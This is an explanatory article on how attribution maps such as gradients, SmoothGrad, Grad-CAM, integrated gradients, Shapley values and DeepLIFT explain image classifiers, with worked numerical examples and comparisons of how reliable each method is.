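# How reliable attribution maps are for explaining image classifiers, and how context changes them

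## What an attribution map is asked to explain

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "ship", to a picture. Deep neural networks have dominated the field since 2012, when one called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection. A deep network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Its answers are often right, but how it reaches them is hard to follow. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, attributes this difficulty to the length and complexity of the computation and to its use of pixels as inputs, which mean very little individually. A doctor can sensibly ask how much a patient's age counted in a risk formula, but there is little point in asking the same about a single pixel.

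An attribution map summarises the computation for one image. It gives each pixel or region a number that should express how much that part counted for or against a chosen output of the classifier. Researchers usually display the numbers as a heatmap in the shape of the picture, often with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. "Saliency map" and "sensitivity map" are common alternative names, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several more. (In vision research "saliency map" can also mean a prediction of where people will look first, which is a different subject.)

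### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, an image is a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has three such numbers per pixel, so 1.44 million in all. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, shrink the problem to four grey pixels with brightness 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. Their classifier has one weight for each pixel and class. It multiplies each brightness by its weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. For "cat" the sum is

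0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same calculation with different weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". These raw scores are called logits. The classifier predicts "dog" because that class has the highest logit.

Logits can be negative and do not add up to one, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. In the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

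If the dog logit rises from 0.3 to 2.2 and the other two logits stay the same, the probability of "chicken" falls from 0.69 to 0.43. An explanation of the probability therefore mixes evidence for one class with evidence for its rivals. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the main methods, treats the logit as the quantity to explain.

A deep network repeats the multiply-and-add step over many layers. Between layers it applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The last layer still produces one logit per class, but a pixel no longer has one fixed weight, since its effect now depends on the other pixels. For any particular image, we can still compute the gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the logit rises as each pixel gets brighter. For the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the cat logit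 is the row of weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0) whatever the image, but for a deep network it generally differs from one image to the next.

### The wolf and husky classifier

People want attribution maps largely because a classifier can reach the right label for a bad reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the standard example in *Why Should I Trust You?*, to show the usefulness of their explanation method, LIME. They hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on them using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

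Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained the classifier to be bad, to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. At that stage, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow for the misclassified husky. After that, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

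That is a large shift in a small sample. Some of it may come from looking at the pictures a second time, since no comparison group did so without the explanations. The experiment is also evidence more about readers than about maps. Ribeiro and colleagues had built the flaw into the classifier, so they knew the answer in advance, which someone examining an ordinary classifier would not.

### Target class, object, context and baseline

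The *target class* is the class whose score the map explains. For the husky photograph, it is "wolf". It need not be the correct class or the one the model predicts. For another photograph, the Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and Ribeiro and colleagues produced a different map for each class. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

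The *object* is the thing to be classified, in this case the dog. The *context* is everything else in the picture, including the snow and any other objects. The person looking at the picture makes this division. The classifier receives a single grid of numbers, with nothing to mark which ones belong to the dog.

A *baseline* is a reference input that stands for a feature being absent. It is necessary because a pixel always has some value and can't simply be left out. According to Sarpong and Commey, common choices include an input of all zeros (for an image, usually black), the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. None of them is neutral in every case. For example, *LIMEtree* (2020) questioned the husky explanation because filling a patch of snow with its own average colour leaves an off-white area that still resembles snow.

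The four-pixel classifier makes it easy to check how much an attribution map depends on the baseline. Each pixel's share of the cat logit is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the baseline brightness, which is 0 for black and 128 for mid-grey.

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight for "cat" | Share, black baseline | Share, grey baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | 0.2 | +11.2 | −14.4 |
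| 2 | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 | −51.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.1 | +2.4 | −10.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | +4.0 | −252.0 |
| Total | | | −97.9 | −328.3 |

Each total equals the cat logit for the image (−96.8) minus the cat logit for the baseline (1.1 for black, 231.5 for grey), a property called *completeness*. With the black baseline, pixel 1 counts in favour of "cat" and only pixel 2 counts against it. With the grey baseline, pixel 1 counts against "cat" and most of the total comes from pixel 4, which is nearly black and so far from grey. Both columns are correct, and they differ because they compare the image with different baselines.

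### Four questions

Researchers have not settled on one meaning for a pixel's "contribution". Sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley value and filter activation have all served as definitions, by the count in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Behind these terms, and behind a good deal of talk about what a classifier "looks at", are four questions that readers often run together:

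1. How would the score change if a pixel changed slightly?
2. How would the score change if a region were absent?
3. How much of the score should go to each region, if the shares have to add up?
4. What has the model learned in general?

Gradient methods measure the effect of slight changes. In the table, pixel 4 has the steepest slope, with one extra unit of brightness adding 2.0 to the cat logit. But its contribution relative to a black baseline is only 4.0, much smaller in magnitude than pixel 2's. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity and contribution have different units. Sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input, and contribution in output.

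*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would restore the hidden parts of the bird and probably raise the rooster score. A map meant to explain where the existing score came from should instead rank the red comb and wattle highest, because they are evidence of a rooster and the flowers are not.

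Removing a pixel changes the input more than nudging it does. Blacking out pixel 2 raises the cat logit from −96.8 to 18.7. An early version of this test for photographs slid a small grey square across the picture and recorded how far the target-class score dropped at each position. Bau notes that for one image, the label "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. According to *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), many methods that never cover any part of the image are also based on removal.

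In the four-pixel classifier, the effect of blacking out a pixel equals its share of the score against a black baseline. This no longer holds once pixels interact. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a logit of 10 if at least one of two snow patches is visible, and 0 if neither is. Covering either patch alone changes nothing, because the other is still visible, so single removals give neither patch any importance. But covering both lowers the logit by 10, and any scheme that shares out the score has to assign those 10 points. Five each is the obvious split. Relevance propagation and Shapley values are two families of rules for dividing the score in less obvious cases.

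A single map covers one image, so it cannot show what the model has learned, which concerns its behaviour over all images. Ribeiro and colleagues say of their own method that a feature important to one prediction may matter little to the model overall, and vice versa. They could describe their classifier's general rule because they had chosen its training photographs and had checked its answers on 60 others.

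Even then, the rule "snow (or light background at the bottom)" was ambiguous, since the classifier could have picked up something about snow or only about brightness low in the frame. A highlighted patch does not show which. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the gap between "where" and "what". Attribution shows which part of the image mattered, but people have to guess which property of that part the classifier used.

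Papers differ in what they mean by "local" and "global". *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls an attribution global if it depends only on the model and local if it also depends on the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses "local" for the effect of tiny changes to the input and "global" for contributions measured against a baseline. Its global attributions still explain one input, so they are local under the first definition.

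### What the model uses and what is informative

A model uses a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, can change the score. A feature is informative about the class if knowing it changes the odds of the class in some dataset. Only the first is a fact about the model, and a model can ignore an informative feature or use an uninformative one.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example of an informative feature that a model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model could not use body mass index because it was not an input. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, but another, which takes account of correlations in the data, gave it some because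 it is correlated with features the model does use.

Conversely, a model can improve its predictions by using a feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own, called a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues describe a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure itself tends to shift with age, so a good model will use age to judge whether a person's blood pressure is unusual. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressors.

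Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should track the features a model uses or the features that are statistically related to the class. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the class. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In their test on real loan data, changing the features ranked highest by the model's use of them lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those ranked highest by correlation. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the world rather than one fitted model, and in a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the correlation-based ranking recovered more of them. The purpose-based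 view seems more workable, provided that whoever presents a map states which of the two it is supposed to show.

In the husky experiment, the classifier used the snow, which was informative only within 20 hand-picked photographs. A *shortcut* is a feature like this, which goes with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. To identify snow as a shortcut, we need to show that the classifier's score depends on it and that it is a poor guide to wolves where people will use the classifier. An attribution map can provide evidence of the dependence, but we need other photographs to find out how often wolves and huskies stand in snow.

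## Maps from gradients

Gradient methods start from the slopes of the target-class logit. A network first computes the logit from the image, layer by layer, in the forward pass. The backward pass, or backpropagation, then goes from the logit towards the pixels, multiplying the slopes of successive layers. This is fast. In a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 27 milliseconds per map for the gradient method Grad-CAM and 11 seconds for sliding a patch across the image.

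### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Close to a given image x₀, the score S of a deep network is also nearly linear:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w is the gradient of S at x₀.

They used w in place of the weights. A colour pixel has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest after dropping the signs:

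M(pixel) = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|).

A pixel with colour slopes of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1 gets the value 0.8, the largest of the three when signs are ignored. The method needs only an image and a target class, and it returns one number for every pixel in the image. It discards the direction of the effect, the two smaller slopes and the pixel's own brightness.

Simonyan and his co-authors tested the maps by using them to find objects. They took the pixels with the highest values, extended the region to neighbouring areas of similar colour, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned from image labels without object locations, so the largest gradients must tend to lie on or near the object. The test gives much less evidence about whether the value at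 any single pixel is meaningful.

### Gradient times input

A steep slope at a pixel does not imply a large contribution, as pixel 4 of the four-pixel classifier showed. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the pixel:

R(pixel) = x × ∂S/∂x.

The result has the same resolution as the image, and its values normally keep their signs. For the four-pixel classifier, it matches the shares for a black baseline. In a deep network, the values need not add up to the score, because the slope at the image may differ from the slopes along the path from black to the image.

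According to Ancona and colleagues, researchers first proposed multiplying gradients by the input to make maps sharper. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the picture will produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. They also note that a pixel with the value 0 can never appear in the map, so if black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background cannot highlight the ball. Many networks first subtract the average colour of the training images, in which case pixels of that colour disappear instead. Multiplying by the input amounts to choosing a baseline, even if the user did not mean to.

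### Saturation

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero. *Saliency Maps* explains this with a tiny network that has two inputs. It uses ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The score 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 0 when both inputs are 0. It rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs equal 1, a slight change to either leaves the score unchanged, so both slopes are zero and the plain gradient map is blank. Gradient times input is also blank, since 1 × 0 = 0, even though the two inputs together raised the score from 0 to 1.

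The zero slopes are correct, because slight changes have no effect here. But these slopes do not measure how much each input contributes. Removing one input at a time would not help either, for the same reason as with the two snow patches in the previous section. Integrated gradients, covered in the next section, deals with the problem by averaging the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image.

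Softmax is another source of saturation. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A gradient map of the probability therefore fades as the classifier becomes more confident, which is another reason to explain the logit instead.

### Why the maps look noisy, and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of deep networks tend to look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradients fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked one pixel's gradients along the straight line between the original and the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially. Training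 rewards correct labels but does not require gradients to vary smoothly.

For example, suppose a classifier's score depends on the brightness x of one pixel as f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x), for x between 0 and 1. The score never differs from x by more than 0.01, so its plot would look like a straight line. But its slope is 1 + 2 cos(200x), which varies between −1 and 3. If two neighbouring pixels both affected the score this way, the map could give them values of opposite sign even though their brightness was almost the same.

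SmoothGrad averages the slopes over a small neighbourhood. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise).

For the one-pixel example, the average of 50 slopes would usually be within about 0.2 of the underlying trend of 1. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The map keeps the image's resolution but loses any detail in the slopes finer than the noise. It also describes slightly altered versions of the image instead of the image itself.

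SmoothGrad hardly helps with saturation. In the two-input network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input would bring the sum below 1 in only about one in 5,000 copies, so a map from 50 copies would almost always be blank.

Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by eye, inspecting 200 random images and finding its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove real information. Nishankar and colleagues later measured how much maps change when the image changes slightly. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the plain gradient scored 0.77 and SmoothGrad 0.24, where lower means more stable. But SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, so it should be stable under noise, and its lower score doesn't show that it is closer to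 what the network computes.

The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, giving the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to samples with out-of-range pixels and reports that they make up as much as 12.6% of all samples.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. DeconvNet, an older method, blocks any signal that is negative in the backward pass, whatever the ReLU's input was. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains.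 The table applies each method to four units with made-up values.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the effect in terms of paths through the network. A pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path on which every unit is active and every slope is positive. Most pixels have no such path, so the map is mostly empty, with crisp lines at full image resolution.

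The rule can also discard evidence for the class. When both inputs to the two-input network are 0.2, the network is not saturated. Raising either input raises the score, and the plain gradient is correctly 1 for both. But the inputs raise the score by shrinking a quantity that the network subtracts, so the gradient reaching the ReLU in the backward pass is −1. Guided backpropagation sets this negative gradient to zero and returns a blank map. Any feature that helps a class by suppressing evidence against it is liable to disappear in the same way.

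Guided backpropagation maps also depend little on the target class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the "cat" and "dog" maps for a photograph of both animals were nearly identical. Smilkov and colleagues judged guided backpropagation the sharpest of the methods they compared, but the weakest at telling classes apart. Maps that barely change with the class can't explain much about why a classifier chose one class over another. The method also fails randomization tests, which a later section describes.

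### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in late layers often respond to parts of objects, and their feature maps still roughly preserve the layout of the picture.

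Selvaraju and colleagues give each feature map Aₖ a weight αₖ, equal to its average slope over all positions. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

L(position) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(position)).

For VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells from an image 224 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures. The map loses all detail finer than a cell, all net evidence against the class, and any difference in slope between positions in a feature map. Rescaling also hides the strength of the evidence, so weak support for a class can look as vivid as strong support.

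Unlike guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM responds to the target class. It marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer" in the same photograph on which guided backpropagation failed. When Selvaraju and colleagues used maps from VGG-16 to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for plain gradients. To recover fine detail, their Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

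Different gradient methods can produce incompatible explanations of the same prediction. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog with a book, which VGG-16 labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Nobody knows what VGG-16 used in this photograph, so the Grad-CAM map may be correct even though it seems absurd.

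### Highlighting regions that the network cannot use

To find out whether a map is wrong, we need a network that is known to ignore part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one by modifying VGG-16, whose last feature maps have 14 rows. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. Each cell in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image, so the top five rows still receive information from well down the image. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect on the output.

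After training, the masked network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of test images, each with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part. One set combined pairs of ImageNet photographs, and the other came from an image generator. They scored each map by dividing the magnitude of the values in the blind part (the square root of the sum of their squares) by that of the whole map. A correct map would score 0.

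| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other methods in the table are variants of Grad-CAM. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM scores higher than this, so it does favour the visible part, but EigenCAM scores no higher.

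Grad-CAM can highlight cells that have no effect on the score because it averages the slopes over each feature map. A cell's slope is how much the score changes per unit change in that cell. Suppose a single feature map has two rows and two columns, with 2 in the top left cell, 3 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The next layer computes the score by adding up the top row and ignoring the bottom one. The slopes are then 1 for both top cells and 0 for both bottom cells, with an average of 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5, which gives 1 for the top left cell and 1.5 for the bottom right. The bottom right cell is the brightest in the map even though it has no effect on the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own slope, which gives 2 for the top left cell and 0 for the bottom right.

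Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple network with random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image contains some activity, including the part the network ignores. The proof covers only untrained networks, so the experiment is needed to show the effect in a trained one.

Ordinary networks don't have a wall of zeros, and placing an object of the target class behind the wall is a deliberately hard test. The averaging problem also depends on the architecture. Some networks, including ResNet-50, average each final feature map over all positions before computing the logits. Every position in a map then has the same slope, so averaging the slopes loses nothing. VGG-16 gives each position its own weights, so the error can occur to some degree even without a wall of zeros. A bright background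 in a Grad-CAM map of such a network could mean that the network used the background, or only that its filters responded there.

### Vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. The common model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patch tokens. The model adds a class token, and each layer mixes information between tokens in a step called attention. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the class token alone.

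Plain gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad need no new formulas for transformers, which are differentiable like any other network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared gradient-based maps from ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks, and the transformer's maps consistently showed the grid of patches.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, identify another source of instability. A transformer multiplies its tokens by attention weights that themselves depend on the image. In the simplest case the output is a(x) × x, and its slope has two parts:

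a(x) + a′(x) × x.

The first part is the current weight, and the second reflects how the weight would change if the input changed. With x = 1, a weight of 0.5 and a weight change of −3 per unit of input, the slope is −2.5, even though the input currently contributes +0.5. Wróbel and colleagues drop the second part in every layer and average the rest over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. For ViT-B/16, 78.6% of the resulting map fell inside a box around the object, compared with 55.3% for gradient times input and 56.0% for SmoothGrad. But a patch can also affect the score by redirecting attention to other patches, and the maps leave this out because the effect appears only in the dropped part.

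Grad-CAM needs more adaptation, because a transformer has no obvious equivalent of the last feature maps. The usual approach is to arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a feature map. By the late layers, however, attention has mixed information from the whole image into every token, so a cell no longer represents only its own patch. The last layer doesn't work for the standard model, because the patch tokens it outputs don't affect the logits and so have zero gradients.

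Someone using Grad-CAM on a transformer therefore has to choose a layer, a point within that layer and a way of averaging the slopes. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible combinations for ViT-B/16. They tried many of them on one photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of one another. They then read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had made one. If a paper doesn't report which combination it used, a reader cannot reproduce the map or tell whether the researchers picked it from many because it looked the most convincing.

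Nishankar and colleagues fixed these choices in advance and compared methods across eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. The table gives the share of each map that fell inside the outline. A random map would score 0.18.

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
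| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Swin-B and EfficientViT-B2 are transformers with modified forms of attention. Grad-CAM ranks first on three of the four networks and last on EfficientViT-B2, whose late features are spread much more evenly over the image. Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by how often a map's brightest point fell in a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. The networks differ in size as well as design, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible, but a method's performance on ResNet-50 is clearly a poor predictor of its performance on a transformer.

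A map scores well on these measures if it highlights the object, whether or not the classifier used the object. A correct map of the wolf and husky classifier would score badly because it would highlight the snow. Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness, which is how well the attribution values match the changes in output when parts of the image are altered. With standard settings, every method scored close to zero on every network, and the differences between methods were no larger than expected by chance.

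## Maps from removing pixels and from dividing up the score

Gradients measure the effect of slight changes. We can find out how much a region contributed by comparing the classifier's score for the image with its score for a copy in which the region is missing. Occlusion does this directly, one region at a time. Integrated gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divide the whole score among the pixels or regions.

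### Occlusion

Occlusion is the sliding-square test from the first section. If S is the target-class logit, each position of the square gets the value

R(region) = S(image) − S(image with the region covered).

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of images to check whether a network was finding the object or just using its surroundings. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, and each value in the map is the measured effect of an actual change to the image.

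The map depends on patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In a similar comparison by Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. A small patch often leaves enough of the object visible for the classifier to recognise it, so the score hardly changes. Occlusion is also slow, because every position needs a separate run of the network. Ancona and colleagues mention a variant that can take hours for one image.

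Instead of sliding a patch, we can search for the region that matters most, which has two valid definitions. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) distinguishes the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident. The region that had to be removed was much larger because it had to include the evidence from the other seals too.

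### Integrated gradients

For the two snow patches of the first section, occlusion with single patches gives values of 0 and 0, which leaves the 10 points of the "wolf" logit unexplained. A complete method has to share them out. In symbols, completeness for an image x and a baseline x′ means that

Σ Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x′).

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, achieve this by changing the baseline gradually into the image. They average each pixel's slope along the straight line between the two, then multiply the average by the pixel's total change:

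Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dt, with the slope taken at x′ + t(x − x′).

Each small step along the line changes the score by the sum of every pixel's slope times its movement. Adding up all the steps gives the full change in the score, so the method is complete.

Averaging the slopes along the path fixes the problem in the previous section's saturation example, where f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, each input equals t along the path, and their sum is 2t. The slopes are 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so it gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the score's rise from 0 to 1.

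Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points (t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), two of the five slopes are 1, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 points, each input gets 0.495. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually keep the error within 5%, and they advise checking the total and adding points if the error is too large.

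Other paths are possible besides a straight line. If we raised x₁ from 0 to 1 first and x₂ afterwards, x₁ would get the whole point and x₂ nothing. That map is complete too, but it treats two interchangeable inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods based on a single path, only the straight line always gives interchangeable inputs equal shares. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results are only as persuasive as their axioms, and someone who wants to know what happens when a region disappears may not care about every axiom.

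### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For an image, we start from the baseline and restore the regions one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. The result depends on the order, so we average over all possible orders. If v(A) is the score with only the regions in the set A visible, the value of region i among n regions is

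φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A with i) − v(A)],

where the sum runs over every set A that excludes i, and |A| is the number of regions in it. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in A come before i. With three regions, it is 1/3 when A is empty, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two.

The two snow patches can be added in only two orders. Whichever patch comes first raises the logit by 10, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 5. The method is complete because the changes in any single order add up to the full difference from the baseline.

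Shapley values and integrated gradients can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, the first input is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, since the score stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. I agree that the arithmetic doesn't settle it, because only the first input limits the score, but the second is just as necessary.

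We can't compute the average exactly for most images, because even if we group the pixels into 50 regions, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders. The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders, which takes about one run of the network per region for each order. In the snow example, a patch gains either 10 or 0 in a random order, so an estimate from 100 orders has a standard error of 0.5, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 10,000 orders. The total is exact however few orders we sample, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

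*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes Shapley values as a form of occlusion that uses a much broader set of patterns of hidden regions. Most of the resulting images mix parts of the photograph with the baseline and are unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts the values. Each Shapley value also averages a region's effects across many different surroundings.

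### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, offer a faster way to divide the score. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network once on the image and once on a baseline, which they call the reference. It then divides the difference between the two outputs in one backward pass. Where ordinary backpropagation multiplies slopes, DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of differences. For a ReLU, its Rescale rule uses

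multiplier = change in the ReLU's output / change in the ReLU's input.

In the saturated network, the ReLU's input is 1 for the baseline and −1 for the image, so its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, even though the slope at the image is zero. Each input enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the network subtracts the ReLU's output, so the two minus signs cancel and each input gets 0.5, as it did with integrated gradients.

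DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Suppose a ReLU has a single input and a bias of −10, so it outputs zero until the input exceeds 10. Gradient times input assigns nothing to an input of 9.9, but assigns 10.1 to an input of 10.1 and −10 to the bias. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to the input of 10.1, which equals the rise in the output.

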